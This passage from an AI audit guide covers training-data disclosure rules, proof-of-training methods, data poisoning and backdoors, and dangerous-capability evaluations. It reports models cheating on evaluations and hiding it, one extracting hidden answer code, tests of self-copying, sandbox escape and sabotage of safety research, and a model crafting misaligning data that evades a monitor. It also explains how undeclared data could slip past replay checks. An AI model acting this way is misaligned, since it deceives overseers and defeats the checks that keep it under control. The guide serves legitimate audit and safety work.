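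The developer must name the top 10% of the domains it scraped, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies must name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. If Model A's developer scraped 20 million domains, it would have to list 2 million. Those probably supplied well over 10% of the text, since big sites hold so much of it. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site but not a photographer's small website. The Commission recommends that developers tell people like the photographer, on request, whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary.

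The list also covers only data collected by the developer's own crawlers or by crawlers working for it. A developer that uses a ready-made public dataset, such as the web archive Common Crawl, reports the dataset instead, and has to name it only if the dataset exceeds 3% of all the public datasets the developer used for that type of content. If two developers trained on the same web pages, one could therefore list millions of domains and the other a single dataset.

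California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. The text, in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of their training data, with twelve items, before each release or substantial modification. It covers generative AI released since 2022 and made available to Californians, free or paid, with no compute or revenue threshold. The law counts testing and validation as part of training, so the summary should cover the developer's test data as well.

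| | EU summary | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains, with a shorter list for smaller companies | No list of domains, only the sources or owners of datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has licences, and for what type of content | Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets, and their sources or owners |
| Amount of data | One of three broad ranges for each type of content | Number of data points, which may also be a range |
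| Synthetic data | Which models wrote it, or a description of them if they aren't on the market | Whether the developer used it |
| Removal of illegal content | General description of the measures | Whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in the law itself |

The EU's form is more useful to an auditor than California's AB 2013, mainly because it asks for the domain list and the names of the models that generated synthetic data. California asks for some things the EU doesn't, such as when the developer first used each dataset. The law firm Alston & Bird's *California Passes Generative AI Training Transparency Bill* points out that AB 2013 sets no fines, so a developer has less to lose by being vague.

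Early compliance with the EU rule was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The rule had applied to new models since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. They graded five documents from other developers. The document for the Swiss model Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. A data document for Microsoft's Phi-4, which Microsoft had not labelled as the official summary, got a D and an F. Its answer to a question about public data was that Microsoft follows all relevant laws on personal information.

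Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules.

Even a well-written summary may be impossible to check. Bria AI, which makes an image model, reported that it had trained only on licensed data. The template asks for little about licensed data, so Blankvoort and colleagues could give the summary an A for usefulness although Bria had little to disclose. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't confirm it from the document. The AI Office can check that a developer has filled in the form correctly, but the European Commission says it won't check whether particular works went into a model. An auditor should treat the summary as a set of claims and compare them with the crawl logs and the files.

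### Test questions in the training data

Many tests are public, so a crawler can collect the questions along with the answers. Suppose Model A can solve 60% of a 500-question test without memorised answers, but has memorised the answers to 100 questions. It will get those 100 right and about 240 of the other 400, for a score of about 68%.

On a test of dangerous capabilities, a leak like this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. A leaked safety test is worse because it can make the model look safer than it is. If the training data contains the harmful requests from a public test, each followed by a refusal, the model may refuse those requests and still answer similar ones.

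Auditors usually search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. This catches direct copies but misses translations and paraphrases. Synthetic data can also contain questions from a test the developer never downloaded, if the model that wrote the data had memorised them. The auditor can look for such leaks by writing new questions of the same difficulty. If Model A scores 68% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, a leak is a likely explanation.

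### Proving which data the developer used

So far the auditor has relied on the developer's files, and a dishonest developer could leave some out. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Most practical versions rely on the fact that training is nearly deterministic: the same starting weights, data, order and settings give almost the same result. A typical version works like this:

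1. Before training, the developer fixes the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, and gives the verifier a hash of it.
2. During training, it records a hash of each batch of data and regularly saves the weights.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some stretches of the run. For each one, it loads the weights saved at the start and trains on the recorded data.
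4. If the result differs too much from the weights saved at the end of the stretch, the verifier rejects the proof.

The training records have to go back to the first step. Otherwise, as *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out, a developer could train on a private dataset first and then continue on the approved one. The choice of which stretches of training to check also matters. An early method called proof of learning chose them by a rule of thumb, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) notes that other researchers found ways to fool it.

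Replaying even a small part of a frontier run is expensive. Replaying 1% of Model A's training would take 2 × 10^24 operations, or about 1.4 million hours on one of the chips from the earlier compute example. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost almost $3 million, which could easily exceed the cost of the rest of a level 2 audit.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, shift most of this work to the developer. At each training step, their software records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights in a signed log. It computes the fingerprint by projecting the weights onto fixed directions. The software also replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random, during training, and the verifier only needs to check the log. A developer who secretly changes the weights must either change a great many, which a replay is likely to catch, or alter the fingerprint.

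With this method, training a model with 2 billion parameters took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. If Model A's run takes 58 days, the same slowdown would add about 11 days. This overhead is small compared with that of proofs that rely on cryptography alone. Liu and Sharma cite one that needs just under a second per training step for a model with only 10 million parameters.

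The chance of catching a developer who slips in undeclared data depends on how many training steps contain it. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the replays miss all *k* affected steps with probability 0.99^*k*, which is 37% for 100 steps and less than 1% for 500. In the experiments, the software caught nearly every attack large enough to matter, but the researchers had spread the attacks evenly over the run. A developer who put all the undeclared data into a single step would avoid a replay of that step 99% of the time, though it isn't clear how much one step could achieve.

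The method has other limits. Liu and Sharma have to assume that the developer, which controls the machines, can't imitate or alter the scrambled program that signs the log. They tested the method on two graphics processors at a time, but a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The method also has to start with the first training step, so an auditor who arrives after Model A is finished can't use it.

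Choi and colleagues proposed a method that takes less computation. A model temporarily fits data unusually well just after training on it, so the verifier can look for this effect in saved versions of the model to check whether the developer used a given document at a given time. Liu and Sharma found that this doesn't reliably detect extra data, since a model trained on all the declared documents may also have been trained on others.

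These methods can show only that the developer trained on the data it declared. If an attacker has already planted something in that data, an honest developer will train on it and the proof will still pass.

### What records and screening miss

An attacker may be able to poison a model by adding fewer malicious documents to its training data than researchers used to assume. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controlled a certain percentage of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of documents needed stayed roughly the same. Their largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest, so the poison made up a far smaller share of it.

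If the same held for Model A, which is much larger than any model they trained, sampling would be almost useless against poisoning. If an attacker had planted 500 documents among the 15 billion, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including any of them. The origin records wouldn't help much either, because they would correctly show that the documents came from ordinary websites.

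Training documents can look harmless and still pass on a harmful trait. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning," in which one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, explain that the two models must share a starting point, which limits the danger. But a company may well use one version of its model to write training data for another, so the auditor should ask which base model each came from. The EU's summary wouldn't necessarily reveal this, because it requires only general information about unreleased models.

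Clarke and colleagues also found that poisoned data with almost no effect on its own can create a backdoor once the developer adds clean data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In a harmless demonstration, a small model trained only on the poisoned examples never switched to German. After the researchers added clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German 72% of the time with the trigger and never without it. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present, without changing the rate under an ordinary prompt.

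The proposed explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, the model can't learn which of them goes with the hidden trait. Once training also includes the task without the trigger, the model can link the trait to the trigger. An auditor who clears each dataset separately could therefore approve a combination that creates a backdoor. Testing a model trained only on the suspicious dataset could also be falsely reassuring.

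Screening software has similar problems. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model produce training examples meant to misalign a small research model without setting off a monitor much like the ones Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, it succeeded. The test deliberately favoured the attacker by letting Claude practise against the monitor, and Anthropic has other defences. Still, the result shows that data can pass a realistic screen and cause harm.

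This can also happen without an attacker. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained only on examples of good behaviour but applied what they had learned where it didn't belong. On questions about gender equality, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model on harmless statements it believes to be false can also make it misaligned, and that stronger disbelief leads to more misalignment. Two ways of presenting the same false fact led to different amounts of misalignment, and content filters couldn't tell them apart.

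Most of these experiments used small models and purpose-built data, so they don't show how often such problems occur in commercial training, but they do show that reading documents one at a time can't rule the problems out. The auditor should examine the datasets in the combinations the developer trained on, and shouldn't let a clean data audit replace any test of the finished model.

### Trade secrets and confidential inspection

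Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. A rival could copy the mix of data behind a successful model, which is why the EU's template doesn't ask for the exact proportions. Publishing the details of a filter would also let an attacker practise against it, as Claude did.

xAI has challenged AB 2013 partly on these grounds. The encyclopedia article *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* reports that xAI also calls the law unconstitutionally vague, because it doesn't define terms such as "high-level" and "data point". Commentators at the Institute for Law & AI think the trade-secret argument is weaker because OpenAI and Anthropic complied voluntarily. That seems right, but it may also mean that a developer can satisfy the law without revealing much.

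Confidential inspection on the developer's premises avoids most of this conflict, because the auditor publishes only its conclusions. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* suggests a similar arrangement, in which outside verifiers with a legal duty of secrecy check training records. An inspector could also tell rights holders whether the developer used their work, without revealing anything else about the data.

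The auditor also has to keep its unpublished test questions secret from the developer. One solution is to cut the questions into short runs of words, hash each run, and have the developer's computers look for the same hashes in the training data. A match reveals only text that the developer already had. To check that the search works, the auditor can include hashes of passages it has already seen in the data. If the search doesn't find those, the auditor can't trust a result of "no matches".

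Copyright is the hardest part to inspect, because the auditor's notes could become evidence in a lawsuit. A developer that fears this may restrict access to the whole dataset, including data that the auditor should check for poisoning. Model A's developer and auditor could reduce the problem by having separate teams review copyright and poisoning and write separate reports, so that a dispute over licences doesn't stop the safety work.

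## Measuring dangerous capabilities

To find out how dangerous Model A is, the auditor has to give it dangerous tasks, in a setting where it can't do any damage, and see how much of each one it can complete. Even perfect records of its training data wouldn't be enough, because nobody can reliably work out from the data what a model has learned to do. Most safety schemes cover at least cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the model, and the automation of AI research.

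### Designing a test

The evaluator first describes how the harm would come about. For example, "Someone with no security training uses Model A to take over a small company's network" specifies the attacker, the target and the result, while "Model A is good at hacking" is too vague to test. According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR’s evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR considered three threats in that evaluation: automated AI research, models that copy themselves beyond human control, and strategic sabotage.

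Evaluators can't let a model take over a real company, so they next look for tasks that need the same skills. In a capture-the-flag task, for example, the model must break into a prepared computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, which software can check. Real work is usually messier, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

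The tasks need a secure environment, which is harder to build than it sounds. When AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox in April 2026, the agent worked out the institute's name and inferred who one of its operators was. Cutting off the internet makes a test safer but may lower the score, and a human attacker would have internet access. AISI therefore left the internet on in some tests, including one in July 2026 in which agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used other AI models to simulate the whole environment. Nothing real was at risk, but although such a test shows what a model attempts, it doesn't show whether the attack would have worked.

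The next step is elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can. The developer supplies a version that doesn't refuse, and the evaluator gives it suitable tools and enough time. METR first adjusts its set-up on a small group of practice tasks and then runs the model on a larger, separate group. If it used the same tasks for both, it could fit the set-up to the test and overestimate the model. METR runs the model six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take a day, but because of crashes and faulty tasks the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

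Scoring includes checking for cheating, which may make a score too high. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its cyber tests, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. The news site The Decoder reports that the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Finally, the evaluator needs something to compare the score with, such as an earlier model or a human expert. METR pays professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as a four-hour task. These times are probably longer than someone who does similar work every day would need, because the professionals know less about the task.

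METR then summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If that horizon is *H*, the estimated chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where *b* describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose Model A has a horizon of eight hours and *b* = 1. It would then have an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 25% chance on a 24-hour task. These are averages, and a model may be good at some tasks and hopeless at others of the same length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

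### Questions, agent tasks, uplift studies and red-teaming

The cheapest test is a set of hundreds of questions, with software marking the model's answers. A very low score is a good reason to doubt that the model could help a specialist. A high score shows that the model has the relevant knowledge, but not that anyone could use it to cause harm.

Agent tasks test whether a model can do the work itself. They are much better suited to hacking and programming, which happen on a computer, than to biology, where somebody has to handle materials in a laboratory.

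A human uplift study measures how much more people can do with a model than without it. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat description and divide them at random into two groups. Everyone can use the internet, but only one group gets the model. Both groups attempt a harmless task that needs skills similar to those needed for the attack. Suppose 10 of 50 people succeed with the model and 5 of 50 without it. The model seems to have doubled the success rate, but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance.

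Uplift studies are the most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or believe a wrong one. They are also slow and expensive, and volunteers may be less determined than a real attacker. If a study finds no uplift, the participants may have used the model badly.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question the model freely. A virologist might spend several days trying to get advice that would save a weapon-maker time. The virologist can follow up on a surprising answer, which a fixed test doesn't allow, and may discover an ability that nobody had thought to test. But another virologist might reach a different conclusion, and results are hard to compare between models.

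### The main risk areas

| Risk | What an evaluator might ask the model to do | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Solve capture-the-flag tasks or take over a simulated network | Whether it could beat a security team that fights back |
| Biological weapons | Answer questions about laboratory work, or help novices with a harmless experiment | Whether a user could get the materials and do the practical work |
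| Loss of control | Copy itself, escape a sandbox, or do safety research that it has a chance to sabotage | Whether it would behave the same way outside a test |
| Automated AI research | Complete long programming and machine-learning tasks | Whether it could choose good research questions and run a project for months |

AISI reports that models already outperform PhD-level biology experts at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in the lab. Once a model beats the experts, a few more points on a question set are weak evidence of how much more dangerous it has become.

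A developer can also assume that its model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, and has added safeguards to match (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). If Model A's developer did the same, the auditor could spend less time measuring those capabilities and more time attacking the safeguards.

To assess the risk of loss of control, AISI separately tests whether models can copy themselves and whether they can break out of a sandbox. It also tested whether early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. Such a tendency is harder to measure than an ability because a model may behave better when a task looks like a test.

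To measure how well a model can automate AI research, evaluators rely heavily on long software tasks, and the result can depend on how they score the tasks. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tested the final version and a "railfree" version, and could read the model's unedited reasoning. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic tools. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

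| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. This judgement is reasonable, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own numbers, which an independent test is supposed to check.

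### AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, is one of the clearest published examples of a pre-release evaluation. It examined the threat of a model that carries out an attack by itself after someone gives it a target and access to the network. AISI explicitly told the model to attack.

In the first part of AISI's evaluation, Mythos Preview attempted capture-the-flag tasks at several levels of difficulty. On the hardest ones, AISI averaged five runs, each using up to 50 million tokens. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

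A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real attack requires many, so the second part used a "cyber range", a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10 | 10 |
| Maximum budget per attempt | 100 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
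| Complete takeovers | 3 | 0 |
| Average steps completed | 22 of 32 | 16 of 32 |

Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three complete takeovers. Its seven other attempts averaged about 18 steps, still more than Opus 4.6 managed, so the improvement didn't come only from three lucky runs.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems.

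AISI also said its ranges were easier than many real networks because they had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

Some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* also reported that GPT-5.5 became the second model, after Mythos Preview, to take over a whole simulated company network in AISI's tests. But this suggests that GPT-5.5 was dangerous too.

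The first results were soon out of date. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview snapshot. An auditor who had tested only that earlier snapshot would have reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower.

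### How much extra effort changes a result

Evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use, mainly to save money and keep results comparable. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The 80% time horizon is the length of task on which a model succeeds 80% of the time. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

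AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so 100 million tokens might take it to around 35%.

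A single run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. That adds up for an evaluator who needs hundreds of tasks and several attempts at each, but it might be negligible for a criminal with one target.

Extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see if it works. They don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget.

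Evaluators can also miss a problem if they have too little time. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1, which is barely enough for one of its usual time-horizon evaluations if anything goes wrong. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review for Mythos Preview before using it more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored internal use.

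Public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, as Brundage and colleagues note, so readers often can't tell whether a low score comes from a weak model or a weak test. Model A's report should at least state the token limit, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts, and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped.

### When models outgrow the tests

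A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. A high score then shows that a model is very capable, but not how capable.

AISI's collection of narrow cyber tasks has become too easy to measure everything models can do. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI keeps the limit low so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their abilities. That is sensible for tracking a trend, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do with more tokens.

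METR (2026) enlarged its task collection because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, but it still regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

Evaluators can write harder tests, but models may soon solve those too. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a more secure network that AISI spent five months building, with no deliberately planted way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did.

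The test is saturated, so the success rate can't show which Astra model is better at hacking. The median cost per success still differs, at about $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Cost may be a useful measure for other saturated tests too, because more people can afford a cheaper attack.

The result may overstate or understate what the models can do. A configuration mistake meant the models started with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, and no security team was trying to stop them. But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than this test required. In the next version, AISI plans to test breaking in from outside separately from moving around once inside.

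### What is known about CAISI's tests

CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives this figure and announces new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from across the government can take part in the evaluations. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and the government is separately developing a classified cyber benchmark.

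The announcement doesn't name the models or give any scores, so the number 40 is some indication of how busy CAISI is but very little evidence that its testing is thorough. In May, CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that was already public, and its methods are easier to judge from that.

CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on nine benchmarks, two of which used questions that weren't public. It chose the overall set in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones that made the model look bad. To check its set-up, CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores. The model was about as good as American models released two months earlier by DeepSeek's figures, but in CAISI's tests it was about eight months behind the leading American models.

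To combine the benchmarks, CAISI treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of solving it is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models' ability in points, and every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

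This is a careful comparison, but it probably doesn't show the most that either model can do. CAISI allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per hacking task. AISI counts tokens differently, but its limit of 50 million is much more generous. A bigger budget might also change the gap between the models, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens.

CAISI has since assessed other Chinese models. In July, it found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, and worked with AISI to test Kimi K3's hacking ability. The White House's June halt on publication therefore doesn't seem to have covered Chinese models. For American models, which make up most frontier models, the public still has to rely on developers, private evaluators and AISI.

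### Why a test sets only a lower bound

Evaluators usually treat a capability score as a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model takes over a simulated network without cheating, the evaluator knows it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had too few tokens, poor tools or a badly written prompt. After release, thousands of people will have months to find a better approach.

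A test score sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities only under the conditions of the test. A model that can take over an undefended network might fail against a company with a good security team, so a high score doesn't set a minimum for the damage the model would do outside the test.

A test could still clear a model, because a failure is stronger evidence that the model lacks a capability when the evaluator has tried hard and extra effort has stopped helping. Suppose Model A solves 20% of the tasks with 10 million tokens, 21% with 50 million and 21% with 200 million. A bigger budget probably wouldn't raise the score much, although better tools still might. If the scores were 20%, 30% and 40%, the evaluator would have stopped too early.

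AISI now tests the best models with several computation budgets and reports how the score changes. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. Because very large budgets are expensive, it is developing ways to predict their results from runs with smaller budgets.

Model A's auditor could also add a safety margin. If Model A had a two-hour cyber horizon with a small budget, AISI's results suggest planning for about 14 hours. This sevenfold increase comes from narrow cyber tasks and the best recent models, so it is only a rough guide for other risks.

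The auditor should also repeat the most important tests after launch, even if the developer hasn't changed the weights. As computation gets cheaper and tools improve, an attack that was too expensive for most criminals in February may be affordable by August.

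## Reproducing the results

Suppose the developer reports that Model A solved 62% of its hacking tasks, and the auditor checks the result. An auditor who calls the result "reproducible" without saying more could mean any of three things. Model A might have written exactly the same text when the test was rerun. It might have written different text but got about the same score. Or an independent team might have used its own tasks and tools and reached the same conclusion about how dangerous the model is.

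Requiring a rerun to produce identical text is the strictest standard, but it can be the least informative, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer every time. Two teams can also get very different scores from the same logs if they treat cheating differently, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model gives every possible next token a probability and normally picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. The same question should then always get the same answer, but in practice it often doesn't.

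The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4:

- (1,230 + 4) + 4 = 1,230, because 1,234 rounds to 1,230 both times.
- 1,230 + (4 + 4) = 1,240, because 1,238 rounds to 1,240.

Three digits is fairly realistic. BF16, a common 16-bit number format for running models, keeps between two and three decimal digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven.

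The order changes because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identifies this as the main reason hosted models give varying answers. The lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time, which is evidence against the earlier explanation that the processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. The processor is consistent if it gets the same batch, but an auditor can't control how many other customers are using the service.

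The differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same question, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. After that word, the model was continuing a different text, so the two answers could drift further apart.

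### Getting identical output

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

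The lab then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This "batch-invariant" method was slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes based on this idea, but these modes don't always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared the raw scores a model gives each possible next token, bit for bit, while varying conditions such as the batch and how the software divided a long prompt. vLLM's deterministic mode passed every comparison on a Llama model, but on a Gemma model all four deterministic set-ups failed at least one comparison of every type. An auditor who needs identical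 output should test the mode on the model being audited before relying on it.

The modes can also be slow. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server handling 11 requests at once, where the speed of the whole batch fell by 56% when just one request needed deterministic output. It isn't surprising that providers rarely offer this to customers. The slowdown may soon matter less. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that existing modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token, while their own method took only 1.04 to 1.17 times. The largest model they tested had 70 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for a frontier model.

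An auditor who has the weights can run one request at a time. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that this was enough to make a small model's output repeatable as long as the number format stayed the same. Switching between two 16-bit formats still changed the answers.

### How far hardware can move a score

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Nothing else about the tests changed. The table shows the standard deviation of the score across the 12 combinations, in percentage points, for two of the models.

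| Model | 30 competition problems, BF16 | Same problems, FP32 | 500 maths problems, BF16 | Same problems, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which doesn't | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is less alarming than it looks, because the test has only 30 problems worth 3.3 points each, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. On the set of 500 problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers differed somewhere in the text between set-ups in BF16, but the score varied by only about one point.

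With FP32, only 2.2% of the answers differed, but the calculations took twice the time and memory. Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32 for anyone who runs a test once at temperature zero. Otherwise, they recommend leaving the randomness on, running the test many times and reporting the average with error bars.

The second option is usually better for a safety audit. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the behaviour the test is supposed to measure. Suppose Model A gives the harmful answer to a dangerous yes-or-no question 30% of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it would always give the safe answer, and the auditor would report a reproducible result that is wrong for the setting customers use.

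### Comparing two scores

If a model passes a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the true pass rate will usually lie within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one (a 95% confidence interval). "True" here means the rate the model would get on an endless supply of similar tasks.

Suppose the developer reports that Model A solved 62% of 200 hacking tasks, and the auditor measures 54% on 200 different tasks of the same kind. The standard errors are 3.4 and 3.5 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.9 points. The gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about −2 to 18. The developer may have exaggerated, or the auditor may have drawn harder tasks.

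The comparison is much more precise if the developer and auditor use the same 200 tasks. Suppose 104 tasks were solved in both runs, 20 only in the developer's and 4 only in the auditor's. The scores are still 62% and 54%, but comparing the runs task by task reduces the standard error of the difference to 2.4 points. The interval runs from about 3 to 13 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The auditor should look for a difference in the set-up, such as a lower token limit or a missing tool.

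*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a similar example. A score of 50% on 164 questions has a standard error of 4 points. Comparing models question by question and averaging several answers to each can reduce the error of the comparison to 1 or 2 points.

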